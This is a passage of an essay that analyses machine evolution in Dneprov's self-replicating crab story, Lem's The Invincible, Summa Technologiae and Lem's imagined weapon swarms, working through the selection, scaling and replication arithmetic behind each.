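The shortage makes selection harsher and can also reverse which design is better. Suppose the island starts with two crabs, a fast copier and a grabber, each weighing three kilograms. The fast copier's line multiplies eightfold a day, as in the story. The grabber has stronger claws that take longer to build, so its line multiplies only fourfold. The island has about 13 tons of metal, enough for 4,352 crabs.

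Once the ingots are gone, crabs can build new crabs only from old ones. In each round, every crab fights one random opponent, and the winner builds one copy of itself from the loser. A grabber beats a fast copier three times in four, and crabs of the same kind are evenly matched.

| Stage | Fast copiers | Grabbers | Grabbers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Day 2 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
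| Day 4, ingots gone | 4,096 | 256 | 6% |
| 4 rounds of fighting | 3,241 | 1,111 | 26% |
| 7 rounds | 1,791 | 2,561 | 59% |
| 12 rounds | 143 | 4,209 | 97% |

While there are ingots lying about, building strong claws wastes time, and an observer on the fourth day would expect the grabbers to disappear. Neither the grabbers nor the fast copiers change in design after that, but the grabbers take over once the only metal left is inside other crabs. If the island had ten times as much metal, the fast copiers would have pulled further ahead before the fighting began, and with an unlimited supply they would have stayed ahead.

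Fighting also explains why Dneprov's crabs grow. A heavier crab is likely to win more often, but it needs more metal for each copy. If it weighs *k* times as much as its opponents, one victory provides only 1/*k* of the metal for an offspring. When such crabs are rare, they will increase only if their chance of winning a fight is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). A crab of double weight must win more than two fights in three, and one of ten times the weight must win more than ten in eleven. Such win rates are quite possible when a small opponent cannot cut through a large one's shell. In Stanisław Lem's robot war, which appeared a few years later, smaller machines have the advantage instead.

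Sunlight would limit this growth. A crab twice as long, built to the same proportions, has eight times the metal to move but only four times the mirror area to power it. Eventually the largest crabs would spend most of the day charging their batteries.

If each generation of successful crabs is 1% heavier than the last, doubling their weight takes seventy generations. The early population doubles three times a day, so at that rate seventy generations would take more than three weeks, and the ship is due in twenty days. But the crab that won the fight over zinc needed only minutes to build its copy, and at that pace seventy generations would pass before the ship arrives.

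### What Cookling wanted and what the island rewarded

In Dneprov's story, Cookling lists the improvements he wants before the fighting starts. The crabs should be simpler, sturdier and more mobile, copy themselves two or three times faster, and detect metal from further away. In wartime they are to strip an enemy of metal within two or three days.

Fights on the island could make the crabs sturdier, since flimsy ones lose. But the island is a poor place to breed crabs that copy themselves quickly from ordinary metal, because that ability matters most in the first few days, before the struggle Cookling is waiting for. Enemy territory would be like those early days, with metal everywhere and few crabs to fight over it. A large crab that specializes in dismembering other crabs would multiply more slowly there than the one he brought in the crate, and would be much harder to drop in secret.

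A cattle breeder who wants more milk breeds only the best milkers. Cookling could have done something similar, for instance by giving metal only to crabs that had quickly dismantled a piece of armor. Instead he leaves the selection to conditions on the island and assumes that whatever survives will be what he had in mind. He calls the survivors "the most perfect", and Bud asks what that means. Cookling never defines it in terms of the weapon's purpose. He speaks only of crabs that are stronger, faster, simpler and more viable.

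The experiment ends when a large crab kills the inventor for the metal in his false teeth, which Dneprov introduces in the men's first conversation on the beach. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* remarks that the experiment works, though not as he had envisaged. The crab is pursuing its original goal rather than rebelling. The first crab already cut up any suitable metal it could reach, and by this stage nearly all the island's metal belonged to machines that could defend it.

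Bud sees a larger version of the same danger on the second evening, when he asks what will stop the crabs from crawling home once they have eaten the enemy's metal. Cookling replies that a code could switch them off as soon as they appear on friendly territory. But nobody transmits the code on the island, so a crab that can't respond to it because of a copying error does as well as any other, and the error would go unnoticed. Suppose ten million crabs reach the border and one in a thousand has this error. The signal stops all but ten thousand, but those multiply eightfold a day on fresh metal, so in less than four days there are ten million again, and none of the new ones responds to the code.

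## Survival of the small and simple: Lem's The Invincible

In *The Invincible*, which Stanisław Lem published as a book in 1964, machines compete on a desert planet for millions of years. The survivors are no bigger than flies, whereas the winners among Cookling's crabs, which fight for less than three weeks, are the ones big enough to cut up their rivals. Lem introduced the word "necroevolution" in this novel for the evolution of non-living things.

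Some of the novel's ideas were familiar. Szymon Kukulak (2018), in *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje* ("Four Catastrophes and Two Evolutions"), points out that self-copying machines were von Neumann's idea, and that Lem read Dick. Western writers had also imagined aliens organized like a hive. Lem combined self-copying machines with the hive and had them evolve for ages under something like the rules of biological evolution.

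### Lauda's hypothesis

The *Invincible*, a space cruiser with a crew of 83, comes to the planet Regis III to look for its sister ship, the *Condor*. Something had reduced the *Condor*'s crew to the mental state of infants, and they died because they could no longer look after themselves. The land is bare, but fish live in the sea. The explorers find ruins that look like metal cities. They also find a layer of metal fragments in the ground, and at first they suspect that an iron meteorite wiped out life on land.

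To explain all this, Lauda, a biologist on the expedition, proposes that millions of years ago a civilization in the constellation Lyra, whose sun was about to explode, sent out ships in search of refuge. One landed on Regis III, where its crew died but its automata kept running. *Machine evolution in the absence of humanity* (2024), a reader's essay on the novel, adds that these machines had programs for finding resources and protecting themselves, whatever their other purposes. Such programs are enough to start a conflict with anything that needs the same resources or gets in the way.

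The automata fought the native animals and one another. They wiped out life on land but could not reach the sea. Kukulak takes the metal layer to be debris from the period when different kinds of machine competed. Some kinds, the "cities", grew enormous and stayed in one place. These died when the climate cooled and they no longer got enough sunlight. The flies survived, along with some stationary machines that live in symbiosis with them.

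A single fly is harmless, but large numbers of them form a black cloud that can erase a person's memory or disable a computer. Such a cloud erased the memories of the *Condor*'s crew.

### Why large machines lose

In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the 2020 edition, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles traces the flies' success to solar power. Smaller machines need less energy, she writes, so evolution pushed the automata toward smaller forms. This explanation is correct but incomplete. A smaller machine also collects less sunlight, so it gains only because its energy needs shrink faster than its supply.

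As with Dneprov's crabs, the sunlight a machine collects grows with the square of its length, and its mass grows with the cube. A machine one tenth as long as another of the same shape has a hundredth of the surface and a thousandth of the mass, so it collects ten times the power per kilogram. Suppose each machine is a solid cube as dense as water, the solar cells on top deliver an average of 100 watts per square meter, and making a kilogram of new machine takes 100 megajoules.

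| Edge of the cube | Mass | Power | Power per kilogram | Time to collect the energy for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000,000 kg | 10,000 W | 0.01 W | 317 years |
| 1 m | 1,000 kg | 100 W | 0.1 W | 32 years |
| 10 cm | 1 kg | 1 W | 1 W | 3.2 years |
| 1 cm | 1 g | 0.01 W | 10 W | 116 days |
| 1 mm | 1 mg | 0.0001 W | 100 W | 12 days |

With perfect motors, the one-meter cube could lift itself against Earth's gravity at about a centimeter per second, and the one-centimeter cube at about a meter per second. The copying times matter even more for natural selection. In the time the one-meter cube takes to collect the energy for one offspring, a line of one-centimeter cubes could go through a hundred generations.

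The same figures suggest why the cities would die out in a colder climate while the flies survived. If a machine needs 0.06 watts per kilogram to keep running, the one-meter cube can run in full sunlight. If the sunlight drops by half, it gets only 0.05 watts per kilogram and stops, while the one-centimeter cube still gets more than eighty times what it needs.

A large machine could make up for having little surface relative to its mass by spreading its solar cells out in thin panels, though these would tear easily in a fight. It could also use nuclear fuel, if it could find some. Rohan, the *Invincible*'s navigator, thinks of extinct "atomic mammoths" when he looks at the Cyclops, his expedition's most heavily armed vehicle. The argument from surface and mass favors small machines only where sunlight is the main source of energy, so Lem needed the large machines' fuel to run out, or at least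 become scarce.

Intelligence adds to the large machine's difficulties. A big central brain uses power all the time, and an enemy who damages it disables the whole machine. The flies find other machines by their electrical activity, so a powerful computer presumably also makes the large machine easier to find. A swarm has no central brain, so it can lose most of its members and still work, and each lost fly is easy to replace.

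### How the cloud works without a plan

Hayles compares the flies with schools of fish and flocks of birds. In computer simulations of their movements, each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, and its rules take up a few lines of code. When a predator approaches a school, the closest fish turns away first. Its neighbors turn with it, their neighbors follow, and soon the whole school has changed direction, though no fish needs to know where the school is going.

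Lem does not list the flies' rules, but a few would be enough for something like his cloud:

1. A fly that detects an electric current moves toward it.
2. A fly whose neighbors are gathering joins them.
3. When enough neighbors are close by, a fly lines up its magnetic field with theirs and raises it to full strength.
4. When the current stops, the fly drifts away.

Under these rules a computer or a brain attracts the swarm, which disperses once it has silenced its target. A signal spreads quickly even though each fly passes it only to the flies next to it. In a block of a million flies, a hundred along each edge, a signal can get from one corner to the opposite one in 297 steps.

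Magnetic fields that point the same way add up, so flies that are harmless alone can be dangerous in a swarm. If one fly's field were a millionth of what it takes to disturb a circuit, a million flies close together could disable it. A rapidly changing magnetic field does produce currents in nerves and wiring, but Lem invented its power to wipe out a person's memory and leave the body unharmed. Kukulak notes that the plot also needs the extinct land animals to have had a central nervous system like that of vertebrates on Earth. Otherwise, the flies' ability to disable people, whom they had never met before, would be unexplained.

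The crew's machines are just as vulnerable. The Cyclops has armor built for nuclear war, but the armor does not protect its memory. When the Cyclops fights the cloud, the flies alter its electronic brain and it turns on the expedition.

Besides gathering and attacking, the cloud's flies can link up into a temporary brain, which falls apart when its task is over. Kukulak compares each three-armed fly to a transistor, which has three terminals. A single transistor does very little, but engineers combine transistors into logic gates and gates into computers. Doctor Sax, one of the expedition's scientists, admires the cloud's way of building a brain from replaceable pieces, and a cyberneticist remarks that people ought to build their machines differently.

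The cloud may compute for a while, but it has no intentions that last from one attack to the next. Kukulak adds that the cloud-brain never exists long enough to develop a culture. The flies' energy supply may be another reason for its short life. A thousand kilograms of one-millimeter cubes collect a thousand times as much sunlight as a single cube of the same mass, but only if they spread out over a thousand square meters. In a dense cloud most would be shaded, so the cloud would have to run on stored energy and then disperse to recharge.

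### What attrition cannot explain

Lem says much less about how the flies came to exist than about how they fight. Hayles observes that Lem's scenario needs the automata to reproduce as well as survive, and that he meets this requirement only minimally. The automata manufacture themselves, with modifications that evolution dictates, and Lem shows little interest in how this might happen. But evolution cannot dictate modifications, because they have to come from somewhere before natural selection can spread the useful ones.

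Attrition could account for part of the story. Suppose the ship carried ten kinds of automata, one of them small and solar-powered. If the other nine ran out of fuel or destroyed one another, only the small kind would remain, and none of the machines would have had to reproduce. This would bear out a phrase Kukulak takes from the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, that the small lasts longer than the large.

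But attrition could never produce a machine smaller than the smallest one on the ship, or keep any machine going long enough. If a billion flies had landed on Regis III and only one in a thousand broke down each year, the last would fail after about 21,000 years, but Lauda's war began millions of years ago. Lem's automata must have designed and built more of their kind, which the robots in an earlier story described by Taylor and Dorin try and fail to do before erosion wears them out.

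A factory that built flies from a fixed plan would solve the problem of wear, but it would not explain why the machines became smaller or how they acquired a weapon that works on brains. Those changes would require the automata to meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

It is unclear what builds new flies. A fly is probably below von Neumann's minimum level of complexity, and if so it cannot build another by itself. A cloud might be able to, since millions of flies together could store a plan too large for any one of them. *Machine evolution in the absence of humanity* describes the remains of the automata's original programming as a simplified group memory, which could include such a plan. The stationary machines might also build the flies, much as Butler's plants rely on bees to reproduce.

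Deliberate redesign is another possible source of variation, at least in the early stages. Wright's and Campbell's machines design their own successors, and a starship's automata might well do the same. When fuel ran short, they would have had good reason to make their offspring smaller and leave out unneeded computing power. Each generation would then need less fuel but be worse at design, until the machines were too simple to design anything. After that, new variants could come only from copying errors. This would explain how clever machines gave rise to simple ones faster than blind variation could, though Lem does not say that it happened.

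Cooperation is harder to explain. A fly that joins a cloud uses energy on a fight that benefits every fly in the area. Suppose a copying error produces a fly that never joins a cloud, and the energy it saves gives it the same 10% advantage as the machine with the better grip. With a new generation every twelve days, its descendants would go from one fly in a thousand to half the swarm in less than two and a half years. Eventually, when the swarm was attacked, too few flies would respond to form a dangerous cloud.

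Hayles notes that Lem's flies are virtually identical. A swarm of identical flies has no shirkers, but it also has no variation, so it could not have evolved any further. Evolution could continue if whole swarms competed and reproduced, each growing from a few founders. Shirkers would still spread inside a swarm, but a swarm full of them would lose its territory to one that could still fight. Hayles's claim that only the swarm has survival value fits this explanation, but Lem does not describe one swarm giving rise to another.

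The origin of the magnetic weapon is a smaller problem. The flies also use magnetic fields to move through the air, so a field too weak to hurt an enemy need not have been a waste of energy. If a few flies together could already travel farther than one alone, stronger fields might have spread because they improved flight, and become a weapon later.

The fish are a better example of natural selection than the flies, because Lem did not have to explain how fish reproduce. They can sense changes in an electromagnetic field, and they flee when they notice movement on the shore. Lem attributes this sense to their long struggle with the machines. Fish that detected the flies in time lived to breed, and their young inherited the sense.

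Kukulak argues that gaps of this kind arose because Lem deliberately neglected the parts of the novel's world that did not interest him. Zeta Lyrae, the star Lem gives as the aliens' home, could not be what is left of a supernova. The planet's extinct animals, which include giant reptiles, closely follow the history of life on Earth, though Lem wrote in *Summa Technologiae*, his treatise on technology and evolution, that he did not expect Earth's evolution to repeat itself elsewhere. Lem told a friend that he was writing the novel "out of despair and duty", because he doubted that he could publish the essays he cared about more. Kukulak counts the swarm among the parts that Lem worked out in detail. Lem did work out its tactics, but he gave its reproduction no more attention than the aliens' star.

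### Progress without intelligence

In Lem's earliest novels, history moves steadily toward reason. Jerzy Jarzębski (2006), in *Modele ewolucji u Lema* ("Models of Evolution in Lem"), describes how Lem gradually gave up this idea. In *Eden* (1959), space travelers who have tried to stop a massacre on another planet decide to leave after learning that not every society develops in the same way. In the later *Golem XIV*, a computer far more intelligent than any human lectures its makers on evolution, saying that it does not always lead from worse designs to better ones.

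The crew members of the *Invincible* expect an enemy capable of destroying a starship's crew to be at least as intelligent as they are, but the more sophisticated machines on Regis III are extinct. Hayles argues that high intelligence has major drawbacks, such as a long childhood and heavy investment in each individual, and that quite different qualities might be advantageous on other planets. She adds that the most intelligent species has tended to do best on Earth, but that depends on how success is measured. Bacteria are far older and more numerous than people, so Regis III may be less unusual than she suggests.

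According to Kukulak, Jarzębski has also argued that evolution on Regis III corrects the mistakes of evolution on Earth. Golem prefers the single cell to the complex organism, and the flies have a cell's advantages because they are simple and can combine into complicated structures. But "corrects" is a strong word, because it makes the standard durability, which is what the flies are best at. The flies also descend from machines built by intelligent beings, and the novel gives no reason to think that metal flies would have arisen on a planet where no ship had landed.

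*Not Welcome Here* (2023), an essay on *The Invincible* and Lem's last novel, *Fiasco*, credits Lem with recognizing decades early that evolution might continue beyond biology, and with showing how narrowly people think about mind. Fredric Jameson (2023), in *Stanisław Lem and the Question of Aliens*, sorts Lem's encounters with aliens by whether they involve aggression and whether they lead to understanding. The swarm is certainly aggressive, but it is harder to say whether the encounter leads to understanding, since Lauda can explain roughly what the flies do and where they came from, yet nobody can negotiate with them.

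The difference between the crew and the flies is clearest when four of the crew go missing and are almost certainly dead. Captain Horpach lets Rohan decide whether to risk another man to make sure. As Hayles explains, the risk makes sense only if every person is unique and the crew can trust their companions to do everything possible to save them. The flies don't need to rescue one another, because any fly can replace any other.

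Rohan goes himself, and after crossing the planet on foot he concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us". Hayles reads this as Lem's own challenge to the belief that human interests come first. Leaving the swarm alone also makes military sense. If one-millimeter machines double in number every twelve days, killing all but one in a million would set the swarm back by only twenty doublings, or less than eight months. *Machine evolution in the absence of humanity* points out that destroying nearly all the flies would effectively mean destroying the planet. One of the scientists, Sarner, suggests starting by setting off thermonuclear charges in the oceans to deprive the swarm's stationary partners of sunlight.

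The novel's page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, describes machines, including those that people build, as programmed to fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, and says that only reasoning beings can break off such a fight. Kukulak agrees that people can win in one sense, by leaving, but thinks they would lose if they had to stay and fight. The flies' reflexes have served them well on Regis III, where withdrawing would have gained them nothing, but being able to stop is an advantage for a crew with a working ship and somewhere else to go.

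## Technology as a second evolution: Lem's Summa Technologiae

The machines in *The Invincible* evolve after their makers have died. In *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise published in the same year as the novel, Lem (1964) argued that technology also evolves while people are still building it, and that nobody controls its whole course. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and an essay in Nautilus describes Lem's book as a secular counterpart.

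Joanna Zylinska (2013), the book's English translator, contrasts Darwin's view of evolution as an open-ended process with later versions, such as that of the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, which treated it as a force with set tasks. Lem sides with Darwin. He often calls evolution a designer, but he means one without a mind or a plan.

### Two histories with the same shape

Lem opens his comparison by describing the rise and decline of a new species, and only afterward reveals that the description covers machines as well as animals. The species appears unnoticed and at first barely competes with the established ones. A small change in its surroundings then lets it spread, and it divides into many forms and dominates an epoch. Late in its history it grows to an enormous size, and finally it dies out, apart from a few descendants in places where competition is weak.

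| Pattern | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| New types look like old ones | Early amphibians resembled fish | The first car resembled a coach with its shaft cut off |
| They start out clumsy | Archaeopteryx fluttered more than it flew | The first airplane could barely leave the ground |
| They branch | Plant-eating mammals spread over the steppe | The car gave rise to the bus, truck, bulldozer, fire engine and tank |
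| They grow huge before they decline | Giant dinosaurs | The zeppelins of the 1930s and the last steam freight locomotives |
| A remnant survives at the margin | Lizards on islands in the Indian Ocean | Lem's forecast: the motor lawnmower, after hovercraft replace cars |

An old type of technology under threat may also produce a burst of new forms. When television became a rival, radio manufacturers brought out pocket sets and stereo equipment, and cinemas installed larger screens, some of which surrounded the viewer. When helicopters took over short flights, aircraft designers developed planes that could take off vertically. Lem compares this to the way a predator's strategy affects that of its prey.

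Lem even finds a counterpart to the peacock's tail. The designer of a car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive has to run a tunnel for the driveshaft through the cabin, but is free to add tail fins and chrome. These spread because buyers like them, as bright plumage spreads because mates prefer it. Lem is less sure that technology has a counterpart to mimicry. Typewriters and fountain pens of his day had streamlined shapes borrowed from aircraft, but looking fast doesn't make a typewriter work better, whereas looking dangerous protects a harmless insect. A streamlined typewriter may sell better, though, which leads manufacturers to make more of them.

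The parallels show that the two histories have a similar shape, but not that they have the same cause. Zeppelins, for example, had a good reason to be big that was unrelated to decline. As with Dneprov's crabs, volume grows faster than surface, so a larger airship meets less air resistance for each ton it lifts. Engineers who understood this could go straight to a large design. The first cars resembled coaches because builders already knew how to make coaches.

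### Redesign, borrowing and goals

Species and machines also differ in how they change. Engineers can abandon a technology and begin another, but evolution cannot halt a faulty organism and rebuild it on better principles. Engineers also choose their materials freely, whereas all living things depend on the cell, which appeared billions of years ago. Lem thinks the cell is still far ahead of anything people have made. The same basic unit works in a leaf, a muscle and a snail's glands, while pliers, drills and hammers each reproduce a single movement of the human hand.

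For most of history, however, inventors worked much as evolution does. They had the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before a theory of flight. During the Second World War, German engineers lacked a theory of supersonic rocket flight, so they found the shape of the V-2 by testing one model after another in a wind tunnel. Lem compares such tests to the way evolution tries out mutants. But inventors direct their redesigns, since they usually have some idea of what to try next and learn from failures which way is wrong. Trial and error also has a limit, because it can produce a dynamo but not a nuclear reactor.

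In a long note, Lem explains that separate species do not interbreed, while any two fields of technology can be combined, as cybernetics and medicine were. He believes this is why technology keeps accelerating and why its direction is so hard to predict. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs will be useless, but the number worth trying grows much faster than the number of technologies. Lem overstates the contrast, since bacteria exchange genes and many plant species arose from hybrids. It holds well enough for large animals, since a horse cannot acquire a bat's echolocation the way engineers can fit sonar to any ship.

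The two evolutions also differ in whether anyone has a goal. In a passage on Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* page, Lem imagines intelligent creatures that deliberately change their own bodies to suit their surroundings. He distinguishes this "autoevolution" from natural selection, in which a species does not know what it is doing. People know what they want from a particular machine, but Lem doubts that they have ever known what they wanted from technology as a whole.

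### Who directs whom

According to Lem, people moved from gathering plants to growing them over so many generations that each one thought its own way of life was natural. No single person invented farming and persuaded others to take it up. Modern inventions arrive faster, but their inventors still do not choose all the consequences. None of the discoverers of atomic energy, for example, set out to make it possible to destroy life on Earth. Lem compares civilization to a ship that people have built without plans, with enormous propellers and no rudder.

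Lem asks, "Does technology cause us, or do we cause it?" The question sounds more natural in Polish, where the word for technology is feminine and takes the pronoun "she". He answers that the influence runs both ways. People build machines to satisfy their wants, and the machines change what people want and even what they think is right. For example, he argues that killing is such a grave crime because nobody can undo it, and that if doctors could bring back the dead, people would judge it more like a slap.

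In one of Lem's examples, machines come to influence the evolution of their makers. Computers in the United States had begun to suggest marriage partners, and Lem reports that the resulting marriages were twice as stable as others. He imagines that later machines will also compare the couples' genes, first to prevent inherited disease and later perhaps to raise intelligence. Each step looks like harmless advice, but eventually a machine is influencing which people have children together, even though no one decided to let it direct human evolution.

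Lem also asks why rapid technological change began in Europe. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had compared it to a lucky run at dice. In his view, any society might have a series of inventions that reinforce one another, and enough of them would start a chain reaction. Lem replies that luck is not enough, because customs can stifle an invention before it leads to another. He points out that feudal Japan closely resembled feudal Europe, yet new technology brought down feudalism only in Europe. He attributes this to small differences between the two societies.

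Once the process is under way, people can change its speed only within limits. The United States decided to spend twenty billion dollars on reaching the Moon by about 1969, but Lem observes that spending two hundred billion would not have put anyone there within six months.

Commentators disagree about how much hope Lem leaves. The Nautilus essay concludes that technological civilization can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in some way. Lem expects people to build machines cleverer than themselves, but he adds that "cleverer" does not mean "rebellious", and he sees the machines as aids to human thought. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* finds him neither a utopian nor a naive technocrat, and quotes his remark that biological evolution is amoral while technological evolution is not. But a few pages later, Lem calls technology itself amoral and credits or blames its users.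 He then says that even this distinction will not last, since technology changes the users' morals. In her introduction to the translation, Zylinska stresses that politics and ethics usually catch up with science too late to prevent the harm.

*Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, argues that Lem's refusal to settle how technology and biology are related is a strength of the book, and possibly its philosophical heart. The argument is persuasive about control, where both of Lem's answers are partly true, but less so about mechanism, because a population changes differently depending on who does the selecting.

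### The case against evolution as an engineer

In "A Lampoon of Evolution", the book's last full chapter, Lem criticizes living things as an engineer would criticize a product's design. He makes eight criticisms, the most serious being that evolution cannot reach a good design unless every step toward it is immediately useful. His example is the wheel. Even the smallest wheel needs an axle, a hub and a disk, so natural selection has no partial wheel to improve.

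The wheel was a poor choice of example, because biologists established in the 1970s that many bacteria swim by spinning a filament with a tiny rotary motor. Evolution can therefore produce a rotating part, at least on a very small scale. Lem's other example, the heart, has held up better. Whenever the heart contracts, it squeezes the vessels that supply its own muscle, just when the muscle most needs oxygen. Lem proposes an electric heart that would drive magnetic blood cells with a changing field. Some fish have electric organs, but an electric heart and magnetic blood would each be useless without the other. If each change appeared by chance in one birth per million, the two would appear together in one per trillion, and the combination would still have to work.

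Lem also criticizes evolution for losing its inventions. Flying reptiles and birds each had to develop flight from the beginning. A species' best organs disappear when it dies out, and no other branch can copy them while it lives. Sharks and rodents, for example, keep renewing their teeth, but old people lose theirs. Technology preserves inventions better because people can write designs down, but techniques can still be lost. Lem mentions an ancient iron pillar in Delhi whose makers, he says, used a powder technique that metallurgists rediscovered only in modern times.

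Even the great innovations, such as the first mammals, depended on luck. Populations carry many hidden mutations that may take effect when a disaster leaves only a few survivors. Lem compares this reserve to lifeboats stocked at random, where a container marked as food may hold either food or stones. If an island forms and the wind blows flying insects out to sea, a mutation for winglessness will save them, but they may just as easily get one for larger wings.

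These complaints make sense only if evolution was supposed to make good organisms. Lem later answered them himself in *Golem XIV*. In a passage that Lem.pl reproduces, his imaginary computer explains that organisms are only scaffolding for the genetic code, and that any makeshift design will do if it passes the code on. On that view, a weak heart is not a failure if it lasts until its owner has had children. The lampoon is still useful to engineers, who care how long a heart lasts. Lem ends his charges by saying that he is not seriously attacking evolution, and that he wants people to become better designers without repeating its mistakes.

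### Breeding theories

Lem also wanted to borrow evolution's methods. He worried that science would soon produce more information than scientists could handle, and his figures show why faster computers would not be enough. A machine that performs a million operations a second, he writes, can deal with five variables in two hours, but thirty thousand such machines would need several decades to deal with six. The figures make sense if each variable is yes or no and the machine tries every possible rule for predicting an outcome from them. There are about 4.3 billion such rules for five variables and 18 billion billion for six.

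His alternative is "information farming", which would grow theories in a tank. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers pick something to predict, such as the paths of five bodies that attract one another, and decide which variables seem important.
2. Chemists make several trillion large molecules that change over time. Each molecule's changes stand for one possible course of events.
3. A device that Lem calls a sieve measures the real bodies and releases particles whose shape records their current positions. Molecules that have predicted those positions correctly lock onto the particles and settle out, and the sieve discards the rest.
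4. The successful molecules move to another container, where they face the same test against later positions.
5. A new set of molecules then models the successful ones, with different variables left out. Those that still predict correctly have dropped only what did not matter, so they represent a more general theory.

Lem changes the rule of natural selection to suit the farm's purpose, so that whatever represents the environment most accurately survives, rather than whatever is best adapted to it. Dneprov's engineer Cookling had let conditions on the island determine which crabs survived, and the resulting crabs were good at eating other crabs.

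In the steps Lem spells out, though, the surviving molecules leave no copies, so the farm only eliminates wrong molecules. This is a very good way to find a correct one among them. If one wrong molecule in a thousand passes each test by luck, four tests will reduce three trillion of them to about three. But the correct molecule has to be there from the start, and three trillion molecules would cover only one in six million of the possible rules for six variables. The farm could go beyond its initial stock only if successful molecules multiplied with small changes. Lem says that pieces of information should mutate and crossbreed, and he suggests adding Lamarckian inheritance to speed up the process, but he does not work either idea into the procedure.

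Lem relies instead on a good starting point. The English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had proposed an "intelligence amplifier" that would pick out useful ideas from random noise. Lem accepts Ashby's calculation that the molecules in each cubic centimeter of air spell out the binomial theorem in code several hundred thousand times a second. But they also spell out vastly more nonsense, so he would begin with less variety and use existing knowledge to decide what to test. He admits that nobody knows how to make the molecules this would require, and compares himself to a man who taught dragon fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

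Programmers have since bred solutions in software, where they can easily copy the better candidates, vary them and test them again. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, because he expected people to evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it. It quotes his remark that the language of the genes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". Lem admired what a process without understanding can produce, but he meant his farm to grow theories, and deep learning usually adjusts one network step by step, without a population of competitors.

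### When selection costs too much

Selection is most useful to an engineer who has no adequate theory but can easily test many candidates and discard the failures. Lem also describes a case where selection would be far too wasteful. In his example, engineers send an artificial seed to another planet, where it digs into the ground and builds a machine from local materials. An error in the seed's plan could make the machine useless. Evolution deals with errors by producing a whole population, in which some members will be good enough. Lem asks whether the engineer is supposed to grow "a forest of developing machines" and then choose the best.

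The forest would have to be larger for more complicated machines. At an error rate that left about one in four copies of von Neumann's tape intact, only about one in 22,000 copies of a million-mark plan would be intact. Some errors would be harmless, and engineers could add spare information to detect and repair others, as Lem says genes and written language do. Without such protection, they would get thousands of failures for each working machine.

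Lem finds the same method hard to accept in living things. By his figures, 250,000 children are born with serious defects every year, but this does not affect the survival of the species. He compares evolution to a car maker who is content if most of his cars reach the finishing line.

### Does technology meet the conditions?

A car does not build cars, so in Lem's account the replicator has to be the design, which factories copy. As in Butler's account, engineers supply the variation and customers select among the results. A new model inherits most features of the old one, plus any its makers borrowed from elsewhere. Technology can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions even though nearly all its variation comes from directed redesign.

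A popular model earns the money to build more copies and develop its successor, so sales link success to copying. Dick never supplies such a link for his claws, and Lem hardly discusses the role of sales. Stagecoaches disappeared because people stopped ordering new ones. Nobody had to destroy them, though Lem's statement that cars pushed them out could suggest attrition.

His other examples meet these conditions much less well. The Moon rocket had a single customer, and its builders made only a few copies, so there was no population of competing designs. The same is largely true of the first nuclear reactors. In such cases engineers and governments decide what comes next, and the comparison with natural selection adds little.

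It adds most when many people buy copies of the same product, and there it also helps explain Lem's image of a ship without a rudder. A family buys a car to get to work. Neither the family nor the company that sells the car chooses the motorways, the suburbs or the traffic, but millions of such purchases determine how many cars the factories build the next year.

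## Weapons that grow smaller and less intelligent: Lem's writing of the 1980s

In *Summa Technologiae*, nobody steers technology because millions of buyers each choose for their own reasons. Two decades later, Lem described a market with only a few buyers, the general staffs of rival powers, who have no more control over it than the millions did. *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (Lem, 1983) summarizes an imaginary military history from 2105. The narrator says he is publishing its secrets as science fiction because nobody will take them seriously in that form. The imaginary book, subtitled "The Upside-down Evolution", describes how swarms of artificial insects replaced soldiers and heavy weapons.

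### Why heavy weapons lose

At first, cost drives the selection. A First World War airplane, built of canvas, wood and piano wire, cost about as much as a good car, and a comparable Second World War plane cost as much as thirty cars. Lem expects planes to cost a billion dollars each by 2000, and extrapolates that each superpower will be able to afford only twenty to twenty-five new ones over the following eighty years. Air forces have not shrunk that far, but the United States built only 21 B-2 bombers, at about two billion dollars each including development.

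Expensive weapons also make good targets. In the essay, a self-guided missile can sink an aircraft carrier with one hit. If the carrier costs five billion dollars and a missile costs two million, the attacker can miss two thousand times and still spend less than the defender loses.

Complexity also makes failure more likely. Lem writes that a system with a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, is certain to break down. The chance that at least one part fails is actually about 63%, though it rises above 99.99% with ten million such parts. Engineers can add spare computers that vote on each decision, but Lem thinks a long space flight might need fifty of them. Nobody can test a system for fighting a global nuclear war under real conditions. New designs also appear so fast that weapons are out of date before they reach the troops.

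Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper in Lem's future. Engineered bacteria grow circuits smaller than a fly's eggs, and a handful costs no more than a handful of corn. When the rising price of weapons crosses the falling price of circuits, armies start replacing people. Young men in rich countries are also no longer willing to die for their country. Engineers begin by removing the crew from the tank and leaving the rest much as it was.

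### Instinct instead of intelligence

The imaginary historians wonder why earlier scientists struggled so long to imitate the human brain. They calculate, with mock precision, that 97.8% of jobs don't require intelligence. Most work needs a grasp of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. Lem's example is a wasp that paralyzes a cricket, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, and drags the cricket in as food for her young. He suggests she might have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city if evolution had programmed her for it.

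This wasp is also a famous example of how instinct fails. While she was in her burrow, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved her cricket a short distance away. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again, and the same thing happened forty times in a row. Instinct is not always this rigid, since wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three trials. But an enemy who discovered such a routine in a weapon could use it to disable every copy at once.

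Lem argues that instinct must be easier to build than intelligence because it appeared almost a billion years earlier. This argument is weak because engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, and by the time he wrote, computers already played good chess while robots could barely cross a cluttered room. His argument about motives is stronger. An intelligent soldier wants to survive, whereas a bee will sting to defend the hive even though stinging kills it.

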